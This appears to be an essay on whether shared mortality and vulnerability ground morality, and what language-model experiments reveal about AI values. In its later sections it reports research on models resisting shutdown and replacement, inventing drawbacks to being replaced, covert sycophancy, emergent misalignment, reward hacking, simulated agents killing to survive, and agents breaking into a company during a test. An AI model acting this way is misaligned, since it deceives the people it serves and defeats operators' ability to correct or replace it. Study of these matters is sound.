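Some philosophers have argued that much of morality rests on facts of this kind and would lose its point if they changed. Hume, in *Of Justice*, a chapter of his 1751 *Enquiry concerning the Principles of Morals*, argues that justice exists because it is useful, and that it is useful only in the normal conditions of human life, between abundance and extreme need. By justice he mainly means rules about property and promises. If nature supplied everything we could want, nobody would have thought of dividing things into mine and yours. After a shipwreck, people seize whatever will keep them afloat, and nobody blames them for ignoring who owned it.

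He then imagines rational creatures who live among us but are so weak in body and mind that they could never make us feel their resentment. He thinks the laws of humanity would oblige us to treat them gently, but that we would owe them no justice, and they would keep their possessions only as long as we allowed it.

If machines became powerful enough, people would be in the position of Hume's weak creatures. The self-sufficient machinery that Landry describes would also resemble another being Hume imagined, one that can preserve itself and reproduce without help. Hume thought such a being would be as incapable of justice as of conversation.

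Hart applies similar reasoning to the rule against killing. In *Laws and Morals*, a chapter of his 1961 book *The Concept of Law*, he lists some obvious facts that explain why every workable society has certain rules. People can easily hurt one another. They are roughly equal, since even the strongest has to sleep. Their altruism, resources and self-control are limited. If people could no longer hurt one another, he says, "one obvious reason" for the rule against killing would disappear. In his 1958 article, he imagines people with shells like giant land crabs, who take their food from the air and so have much less need of rules about violence or property. He also thinks that concepts such as harm, danger and need would change if people had no general wish to live.

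But Hart's crabs are all safe from one another. A machine living among people might be safe from them while they were still in danger from it, so the rule against killing would have as much point as ever. The machine would, however, lack one of the usual motives for accepting the rule, which is getting the same protection in return. Hart expects that where some parties are vastly stronger, the weak have to submit on the best terms they can get.

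### Lives that have to end

Mortality also affects what people want for themselves. Bernard Williams argued in "The Makropulos Case" (1973) that somebody who lived forever would eventually run out of the desires that make life worth continuing. According to an article for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, he thought the story of Elina Makropulos captured this well. In Karel Čapek's play, she takes an elixir, lives for more than three hundred years, and becomes bored and cold. Nussbaum's "Mortal Immortals", a chapter of *The Therapy of Desire*, discusses particular goods that need mortality. The Greek gods, for example, can't show the courage of Achilles because nothing can kill them.

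Samuel Scheffler makes the broadest case in *Death and the Afterlife* (2013). He argues that we judge achievements by the stage of life they belong to, so learning to read is a triumph at five but unremarkable at thirty. In his view, our ideas of loss, illness, harm and safety also get much of their meaning from our knowledge that we will die, and our choices matter to us partly because time is short, so doing one thing means giving up another.

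In a separate IEET article on this argument, John Danaher points out that Scheffler has in mind a being that could never die, even if it wanted to. Most people who hope for very long lives instead want a life that doesn't wear out but could still end by accident or by choice. An upload with backups would have that kind of life, since a disaster that destroyed every copy would kill her. Danaher still expects a good deal to change for such a person, including what counts as harm or safety. But some values, such as pleasure and understanding, don't seem to depend on danger.

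An upload would also still have to choose between things. A man caught in a flooding channel has perhaps five minutes to be rescued, however long his rescuer expects to live. Most of what Williams, Nussbaum and Scheffler describe concerns whether a life is good for the person living it. Suppose the upload, working through a robot, wades in to save him, knowing that she can lose at most an afternoon's memories. Nussbaum's argument suggests that this isn't quite courage, but it still saves the man's life.

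### Whether the rules could bind somebody they don't protect

A rule that people developed for their own protection can also bind those who don't need that protection. Somebody who lives in a stone house still mustn't set fire to a thatched one. Hart notes that courts apply laws to cases no legislator imagined, and that this often feels like carrying out the law's purpose rather than making a new decision. If the rule against killing exists to protect whoever can be killed, it applies to an agent whether or not that agent can be killed.

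Hume gives this reply less support. He agrees that people's regard for justice has spread from families to whole societies and then to dealings between societies. But he thinks that it spread because people found wider cooperation useful, and that the rules of justice lose their force where they stop being useful.

Shared vulnerability has never guaranteed protection. Slaves were as easily injured as their owners, yet Hart describes how owners could be scrupulous towards each other while losing the sense that slaves were more than objects to be used. He cites a scene in *Huckleberry Finn* in which Huck says that a steamboat explosion hurt nobody, although it killed a black man, and Aunt Sally replies that this was lucky, because people sometimes do get hurt. Owners did not need to take the wishes of the people they enslaved into account, and a powerful machine might not need to take human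 wishes into account either.

Hume's fallback, the duty of gentle treatment, is meant for this situation. Zagorac (2015), in *Hume's Humanity and the Protection of the Vulnerable*, explains that justice applies among those who are vulnerable to each other, while humanity governs how we treat those who can't threaten us. Humanity in this sense doesn't require anything in return, and people can feel it for distant strangers, the dead and even characters in a play.

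But she concludes that it is too weak to protect anyone reliably. People feel it widely but act on it mostly for those close to them. Hume treats some kind acts as duties, such as a father's care for his children, but he regards most as admirable but optional. He also writes that Europeans imagined themselves so far above the native peoples of America that they abandoned both justice and humanity towards them.

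On Zagorac's reading, humanity also depends on sympathy, the process by which one being's feelings reach another. A machine would need something with the same function, and in the food-sharing experiments the researchers supplied it.

Hume's line between society and mere domination may be less sharp than he suggests. In *Hume on Resentment* (1980), Annette Baier notices that he describes the powerless creatures in terms that already sound social, such as command, obedience and possession. A machine that gave people orders and relied on them to understand would deal with them regularly, and some shared rules might develop as a result, even without equality.

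An agent that already cares about people can know what endangers them without facing the same danger. A paediatrician keeps small batteries away from toddlers although she would never swallow one herself. People born without the ability to feel pain can usually tell when somebody else is hurt, and an uploaded person would also remember what it was like to be able to drown. But understanding doesn't produce concern, since a fraudster can understand his victims without caring about them.

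### Other people stay mortal

If an agent has to work out afresh what its own death would be, it may seem that it must also reconsider everyone else's. In the simplest case it needn't. Suppose the upload's utility is a sum of two parts,

U = U_self + U_others

where U_others depends only on what happens to other people. Her neighbours' lives haven't changed. In her new model, as in her old one, a neighbour who drowns is dead and stays dead. De Blanc requires that two models with the same structure should match state for state, and it is natural to extend this to any part of a model that hasn't changed. Translation then alters U_self and leaves U_others alone. She could spend years wondering whether a pause is a kind of death without ever doubting that she should close the gates.

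Real concern for others isn't always separate from concern for oneself. People often decide how to treat someone by imagining themselves in his place, so an upload who didn't mind being paused for a month might see little harm in sedating a neighbour for that long. She would have to ask what he wants, given the life he has. People already do this when they cook for a guest with different tastes, though a mistake here would do much more harm.

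She might also apply one idea of death to everybody. If she uses the recovery map for herself and for a neighbour who has no backup, this causes no problem, because he would be dead on either map if he drowned. But suppose the authority scanned him last week. On the recovery map, he would lose only a week of memories by drowning. He may hold the continuity map, though, and be terrified. Caring about him would presumably mean giving weight to his own view of his death, or at least asking him about it before the water rises.

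Even if U_others stays the same, a new view of her own survival can change what the warden does for other people. Suppose the original warden values her own life as much as the lives of twenty strangers, and wading in to save one stranger carries a 10 per cent chance of death. Her expected loss is equivalent to two strangers' lives, more than the one she would save, so she stays on the bank. Her upload has a robot body that faces a 10 per cent risk of destruction and a backup that fails 1 per cent of the time. On the recovery map, she dies only if the body is destroyed and the backup fails, a 0.1 per cent chance. The expected loss is then equivalent to 0.02 lives, so she goes in. On the continuity map, losing the body counts as death even if the backup works, so the expected loss is still two lives and she stays on the bank.

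This example happens to favour people, but others wouldn't. A language model that counted its whole model family as itself would have far more to protect than one that cared only about the current conversation, and it might see anyone who proposed retiring the family as a threat. Hume and Hart also give us reason to worry about whatever part of a person's decency depends on needing other people's cooperation. An agent that no longer needed that cooperation could drop that part of its decency without changing any final value.

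In the abstract of *Fear, Death, and Confidence*, Scheffler argues that our confidence in our values depends much more on other people surviving after our deaths than on our own survival. This suggests that concern for others may depend less on our own prospects than we tend to assume. A critic can reply that people put so much hope in those who will outlive them because they expect to die, so someone who doesn't expect to die might care less about who comes next. The warden trained an apprentice because she won't always be there to close the gates. Her upload may see no need for an apprentice, but people in the lower town will still drown if the upload leaves the gates open.

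## What today's language models show

Researchers can ask language models thousands of times what they would choose, which they cannot do with a hypothetical agent such as the uploaded warden. These models learn from human text, get further training from their developers, and exist as software that people can copy, pause and replace. Any of these could be the main source of a model's goals.

If models inherit their values from text, they should show something like human concern for people, along with human prejudices and fear of death. If later training shapes their values, they should pursue whatever that training rewarded. If the conditions they exist in shape their values, they should have preferences that suit a being that can be copied, which would have little reason to mind being paused or to preserve one running copy when another survives.

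| Situation | Inherited from text | Shaped by training | Shaped by conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| A stranger may drown | Concern, perhaps more for some groups than others | Concern, if raters approved of it | Indifference, unless the model needs that person |
| The operators pause the model until spring | Reluctance or dread | Acceptance, unless training rewarded finishing the job at all costs | Indifference, if it can resume |
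| An identical copy takes over | Resistance, as a person might resist being replaced by a twin | Acceptance, on the same terms | Acceptance, and more readily than if a different model took over |

A single answer rarely separates these explanations, because a model might accept a pause for more than one reason, so comparisons help more. Testing a model before and after its later training would show what that training added to what the model learned from text. Giving identical models different rewards would show how much the reward matters. Isolating the effect of the model's conditions would require keeping the text and the reward fixed and changing only whether the model can be copied, paused or starved. Few studies make even one of these comparisons cleanly.

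### How many lives for one life

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, asked 23 models to choose between pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the legal right to own property. The models answered with a single letter. The researchers presented each pair in both orders, and then gave every outcome x an average score μ(x) and a spread σ(x), chosen so that the following formula predicted the answers as well as possible:

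P(x preferred to y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ(x)² + σ(y)²) )

Φ is the standard normal distribution function, which here turns a gap between scores into a probability. If two outcomes each have a spread of 1 and their scores differ by 1, the model should pick the higher-scoring one about 76 per cent of the time.

The formula fitted larger models better, and these models contradicted themselves less. In the largest ones, fewer than 1 per cent of sampled triples showed circular preferences like those of Omohundro's traveller. Larger models' scores also resembled one another, even across model families. Mazeika and colleagues suspect this is because the models learned from much of the same text.

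To compare lives, the researchers fitted a curve for each country,

U(N) = a ln N + b

where N is the number of people. On these curves GPT-4o treated roughly ten American lives as worth one Japanese life. It ranked Chinese lives above American ones and Pakistani lives above Chinese ones, although the same model may deny having any such preference if someone asks it directly. It also put its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American.

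A logarithmic curve makes such rates very sensitive to small changes in the scores. If a is the same for two countries, a rate of ten to one requires a gap in b of about 2.3a, and a gap a third smaller would give a rate of about 4.6 to one. So the order of the countries is probably better supported than the exact rate of ten to one.

The source of that order is unclear. People do value some groups' lives above others', but it would be surprising if mostly English text favoured Pakistanis over Americans, and no developer would want to reward that preference. Perhaps later training against prejudice overcorrected. Even though it weights them unequally, a model that would give up a great deal for an American and even more for a Japanese person isn't treating either as an ordinary object, at least in its answers.

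Larger models were also more opposed to futures in which their own preferences, especially the strongest ones, had reversed. Omohundro's argument about goal preservation predicts this, although the models only ranked descriptions and did not resist a change. A simple desire for power would not explain the results, because larger models gave lower scores to outcomes in which an AI gained power by coercion.

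### Asking the same question for a school essay

Mazeika and colleagues had checked that their scores held under changes in wording, including translation into seven languages. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) changed the task instead. They had five models make similar choices among 50 outcomes while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a script for a video blog. For comparison, they also asked the models to choose without a writing task.

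The models' broad ranking of outcomes hardly changed with what they were writing. They ranked saving lives above receiving money, and receiving money above going into debt. The average correlation between the rankings in two contexts was 0.96, where 1 would mean identical rankings. Within that broad order, though, 61 per cent of outcomes changed rank significantly between at least two contexts. For the median pair of outcomes, the ratio between their scores was 2.47 times as large in one context as in another. The rate at which models exchanged money for a human life varied by a factor of nearly two.

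The most uncomfortable example was Claude Sonnet 4.6. When writing a school essay, it ranked preventing a modification to an AI above preventing one human death in six of the seven world regions tested. It did so in two regions for the video blog and in none for the other three contexts.

A language model's preferences can depend more on the task it is given than on how the question is worded. In a related test, Trhlik and colleagues asked Llama 3.3 70B which of two countries was cooler, more beautiful or more democratic. Changing the task shifted its choices significantly in 37 per cent of comparisons, while paraphrasing the question did so in 10 per cent.

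People show some of this instability too. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) cites experiments in which people's moral judgements shifted with the order of the scenarios and the wording of the question, and nobody concludes from such shifts that people have no values. But a model writing a Reddit post may also be predicting what a Reddit user would choose, in which case its answer is mainly evidence about Reddit users. Trhlik and colleagues didn't try to separate a change in the model's preferences from a change in its prediction of what the user expects.

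A life ranked above money in every context, but the exchange rate between them was unstable. A flood controller would need that rate to decide how long to idle its turbines for one stranger, and the rate could change because somebody asked the controller to write up its decision for a newspaper.

### What models do when they have to do it

Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, made 20 models carry out the tasks they chose, rather than only choose between descriptions. In one experiment, a model could do either a short version of a job or one exactly twice as long. Some jobs were tedious, such as putting words in alphabetical order or converting temperatures, and others were creative, such as writing metaphors or crossword clues. Among jobs with the same length of output, the models tended to choose the short version more often when the job was tedious than when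 it was creative, and this difference was larger in more capable models.

Developers sell models partly to do tedious work and train them to be helpful at it, so Wang and colleagues think the models' preference against such work emerged without anyone aiming at it. The models may have inherited it from human writing, which is full of complaints about boring jobs. An agent that never tires would seem to lose nothing by sorting 160 words instead of 80. But a longer list also gives a model more chances to make a mistake, and training that penalised mistakes might produce the same pattern. The experiment didn't compare the models with people or with models before their later training, so its results can't show which explanation is right.

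Another of their experiments comes closer to testing concern for others. The models chose which of two questions to answer, with most of the questions taken from Quora. They preferred questions from people who sounded distressed, which looks kind, but they strongly avoided questions where an honest answer would be unwelcome. If two questions differed only in this second respect, a model would avoid the awkward one about 86 per cent of the time, which corresponds to a gap of about 310 points on the Elo rating scale used in chess.

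A person who cared about the asker might also dread giving bad news, but would often give it anyway. Wang and colleagues call the pattern covert sycophancy. They suggest that training on people's approval first produced models that flattered users openly, and that the flattery became covert when developers trained against it. If they are right, the preference came from the reward and works against the people whose approval supplied that reward.

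Even a consistent preference may not motivate a model to do anything. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) fitted preference rankings for seven models, and these predicted 94 per cent of the choices that hadn't been used to fit them. Wang and colleagues then tried to use the preferences to get better work out of the models, but they report no reliable effect. Some of the values in these rankings, including the low worth assigned to American lives, may be more like opinions than desires.

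### Learning a character from human stories

Researchers can also study a model's internal activity instead of asking it questions. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) found patterns of activity inside Claude Sonnet 4.5 that represent broad emotion concepts and recur in very different contexts. Similar emotions had similar patterns, and the main differences between patterns corresponded roughly to how pleasant and how intense an emotion is.

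Altering these patterns also changed the model's rates of flattery, blackmail and reward hacking, which means getting a good score without doing what the task was for.

*Functional Emotion Without Character* describes the study as finding that the patterns for whoever is speaking now overlap with patterns extracted from stories about other people. The model apparently uses much the same mechanisms for its own side of a conversation as for a frightened character in a novel, which supports the view that it inherited these patterns from text. The finding also complicates Heylighen's claim that models absorb human values without having any of their own, because what this model absorbed changes what it does. It doesn't show that the model feels anything, since a concept can influence behaviour without being felt.

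Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model*, a summary for general readers, explains that training pushes models to act like a character with human-like traits. *The Persona Selection Model* (2026), by Anthropic researchers, develops this idea.

On this account, the text a model learns from supplies many characters, each with traits that tend to go together in people, and later training makes one of them, the assistant, the usual speaker. Outsiders can't easily check which traits a developer was aiming at. According to the RLHF Book's *An Introduction to Character Training*, companies shape a model's character with the same methods as the rest of its training, and in mid-2026 there was still very little public research on how they do it.

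*Emergent Misalignment* (2025), by Jan Betley and colleagues, reports the best-known experiment on this question. The researchers trained GPT-4o further on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote code with security flaws and didn't mention them. None of the examples dealt with how to treat people. When the researchers then asked the model questions unrelated to code, about a fifth of its answers were malicious or otherwise badly misaligned, and some recommended that AIs enslave humans. The original model almost never gave such answers.

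In a control experiment, the user in the training examples asked for insecure code for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a class on security. The assistant wrote the same flawed code, but the broad change in values didn't appear. The difference makes more sense if the model learns from training what sort of character it is playing. Someone who secretly plants flaws in a stranger's program is probably unpleasant in other ways, but writing flawed code for a class doesn't suggest that. If a model came to value whatever it was trained to produce, both models should have come to value insecure code and otherwise stayed the same.

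So training on a narrow task can greatly change a model's apparent concern for people, and human text helps determine the direction. The model's medium stayed the same throughout. It had no body, and anyone with access to the weights could copy it.

### Language models that could starve

In *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, Masumori and Ikegami (2025) had eight language models control simulated agents that could die. The agents lived on a grid of 30 by 30 squares. Moving used 2 units of energy and staying put used 1, while landing on a food source gave 50. An agent that ran out of energy died and disappeared from the grid. Agents could also send messages, share energy, use 150 units to reproduce, or kill a neighbour and take its energy. The instructions explained these rules but didn't tell the agents to survive.

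When food was plentiful, the agents gathered it and reproduced, and some shared it. GPT-4o's agents shared often and attacked occasionally, while GPT-4.1-mini's mostly reproduced and shared very little.

The researchers then put two agents next to each other with 20 units of energy each and no food anywhere. In a separate test, they told an agent to fetch a treasure from beyond a zone of deadly poison. The table gives the results for six of the models, as percentages of trials.

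| Model | Attacked its neighbour | Shared energy | Obeyed the order to cross the poison |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 83 | 0 | 33 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50 | 0 | 100 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0 | 0 | 33 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0 | 17 | 100 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0 | 83 | 33 |

Before attacking, one agent messaged its neighbour, "Apologies, but I need energy to survive. Initiating attack." The neighbour was an ordinary object by the replacement test, since a box containing the same amount of energy would have served just as well. The apology suggests that the model represented the attack as wrong.

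Masumori and Ikegami conclude that learning from human text gives models survival instincts. But if a single instinct were at work, attacking a neighbour and refusing the poison should go together, and they often didn't. Gemini 2.5 Pro killed its neighbour in half the trials but walked into the poison every time. Claude 3.5 Haiku usually refused the poison but was the most generous with its own energy when that energy was running out. The claim that larger models are more aggressive also fits the results poorly, because GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 never attacked anyone.

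All the agents had the same needs and could die in the same way, so the energy rules can't explain why one model killed and another shared. The models presumably also learned from much of the same text. Differences in how their developers trained them are therefore the most likely cause, though nobody tested this directly. Needs alone didn't determine how Yoshida and Man's simulated agents treated their partners either.

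The experiment can't show whether stakes made the models more or less considerate overall, because the agents had energy needs in every version. Some models clearly became less considerate when food disappeared, and one may have become more considerate. The attackers also gained very little. With 20 units left and no food coming, killing a neighbour could give an agent at most about 20 more steps of standing still.

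Adding one sentence to GPT-4o's instructions, saying that it was a player in a simulation game, reduced its attack rate from 83 to 17 per cent. Masumori and Ikegami think this suggests that the attacks reflected a real survival instinct rather than strategic play. It could equally mean that GPT-4o was imitating stories, and that starving survivors kill more often in stories than players of friendly games do. The percentages and their spread fit only six trials per condition, so the drop was probably from five attacks to one. Chance alone would produce a difference that large about 8 per cent of the time.

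### Why a model would want to keep running

Several research groups have found models that avoid or interfere with their own shutdown in tests. *Existential Indifference* (2026) mentions rates of up to 97 per cent in one set of experiments, even with instructions not to interfere. Either an inherited fear of death or a trained habit of finishing tasks could produce this behaviour.

According to *When AI Says It Feels* (2026), researchers have mostly explained models' self-preserving behaviour as instrumental, like that of Omohundro's chess robot, with no fear involved. *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (2026) reports that Palisade Research, one of the groups that tested for this behaviour, suggested it may come partly from reinforcement learning on mathematics and coding problems. A model rewarded only for finished solutions would have learned to get round whatever stops it from finishing.

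Training on human approval may also have contributed to models' preference for avoiding shutdown. *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (2026) cites a 2023 study in which models expressed this preference more strongly after more such training. The text hadn't changed, which suggests that the preference doesn't come from text alone. The 2026 paper also warns that choosing to keep running doesn't show that a model has a motive to preserve itself.

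*Existential Indifference* also describes a 2026 test in which a model had to judge whether new software should replace old software. When the instructions cast the model as the old software, it tended to invent drawbacks to switching. When they cast it as the new software, it dismissed those same drawbacks. People behave much the same way in office politics. Both roles used the same weights, so the model was defending the role in its instructions rather than its weights.

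In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into the company Hugging Face during a test. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August that the agents seemed driven mainly by interest in how the test scored them. This fits a history of training on scores better than it fits a fear of ceasing to exist.

### Training a model to say what "I" means

Kulveit lists things that a model might count as itself, and Hao and Ho (2026) ran an experiment on this idea in *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models*. They trained five versions of each of five openly available models. One version learned to say that it was its weights, and the others learned to identify with a single running instance, a whole model family, a goal, or a set of preferences. Each version trained on 1,200 short exchanges about what it was and when it would end. The researchers removed anything that expressed a wish,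 an intention or a judgement of value from these exchanges, so no version was trained to say that ending would be bad.

The versions nevertheless became protective of whatever they had learned to identify with. Those that identified with their weights rejected a proposal to replace and delete those weights 45 percentage points more often than before. The corresponding increase was 52 points for the running instance, 27 for the family, 24 for the preferences, and only 8 for the goal. The versions mostly became more willing to give up the things they no longer identified with, rather than more resistant in general.

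Hao and Ho then proposed shutting the model down and handing its work to either an identical copy or an unrelated model. The table gives average percentages across the five models.

| What the model learned to identify with | Says an identical copy is itself | Accepts replacement by an identical copy | Accepts replacement by an unrelated model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (before this training) | under 1 | 47 | 58 |
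| Its weights | 70 | 74 | 18 |
| Its model family | 39 | 74 | 28 |
| Its goal | 80 | 95 | 52 |
| Its preferences | 83 | 84 | 13 |
| One running instance | 0 | 11 | 5 |

The top row is the best available evidence of how models regard replacement by default, and it counts against the prediction that conditions of existence shape values. These models could be copied like any other file, but they almost never recognised a copy as themselves. They were no more willing to be shut down when a copy would survive, and they accepted an unrelated replacement slightly more often than an identical one. This doesn't look much like human fear either, since the models agreed more than half the time to be deleted in favour of an unrelated model, and few people would do that for a stranger. Training to be cooperative explains these results better.

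In the next four rows, a model that identifies with its weights doesn't mind being switched off if the same weights survive elsewhere, and objects strongly if they don't. These results seem to match the conditions prediction almost exactly, but every version of the model was equally copyable, and the versions differed in a set of sentences about the word "I". Being copyable seems to affect a model's choices only after something has told it which kind of copy counts.

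This makes the weak claim about the medium more specific. The medium gives an agent options that humans don't have, such as surviving in another building. The model's idea of itself determines which of those options look like survival, and developers can easily change that idea, perhaps without meaning to.

Training models to identify with something copyable also made them more willing to be copied. When Hao and Ho proposed making an extra copy of the model that would serve no useful purpose, these versions approved between 42 and 53 per cent of the time, compared with 15 per cent before the training. They also became more tolerant of pointless copies of other models, but not by as much. The researchers then let the models choose how to set up a more capable successor. Although they hadn't been trained to want descendants, the versions that identified with their family, goal or preferences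 made the successor a continuation of themselves nearly half the time, rather than one that simply followed its operator. Before the training, the models did so 4 per cent of the time.

These were all multiple-choice questions about imaginary situations, and no model had any means of copying itself. Human writing includes much philosophy and science fiction about duplicates, backups and machines that refuse to die. A model told that it is its weights could infer from this writing what such a being would probably say. So the experiment shows that models can work out what follows from a given idea of the self, but not that being copied has ever changed what a model pursues.

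### Too short a life to tell

The same problem affects almost any answer a model gives about its own existence. A calm answer from Claude that it doesn't mind being paused may reflect a preference suited to a being that can resume. But Claude's constitution covers such matters, so the answer might show only that the training worked. A frightened answer would be no easier to interpret, because the model was trained on so many stories about frightened computers.

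Long-term behaviour would be harder to fake, but the experiments have been very short. Hao and Ho's models answered one question at a time. When Wang and colleagues gave models free time with a web browser and other tools, each session lasted at most ten turns. Masumori and Ikegami's agents could survive for hundreds of steps but kept notes from only the last three. In each case the model's weights stayed fixed during the test, so even if an agent starved to death, the model behind it would start the next trial unchanged.

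The conditions prediction has always been about change over time. Its supporters expect that a model trained on human text will gradually stop caring about people, or that its own needs will take over, only after a long period of acting and changing. A fixed set of weights can't drift, so experiments on fixed weights can neither support that expectation nor count heavily against it.

A better test would start with identical models and give them the same work and the same rewards. Half would have backups and could be paused and restored, while each of the others would run as a single copy that nobody could recover. Both groups would keep learning from their own experience for a long time, and researchers would periodically check how much work each model would give up to protect a person who was of no use to it. The researchers would also have to track the rewards carefully, because models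 with backups can take more risks and so might earn more for the same work. A difference that seemed to come from the models' conditions could then be due to the rewards.
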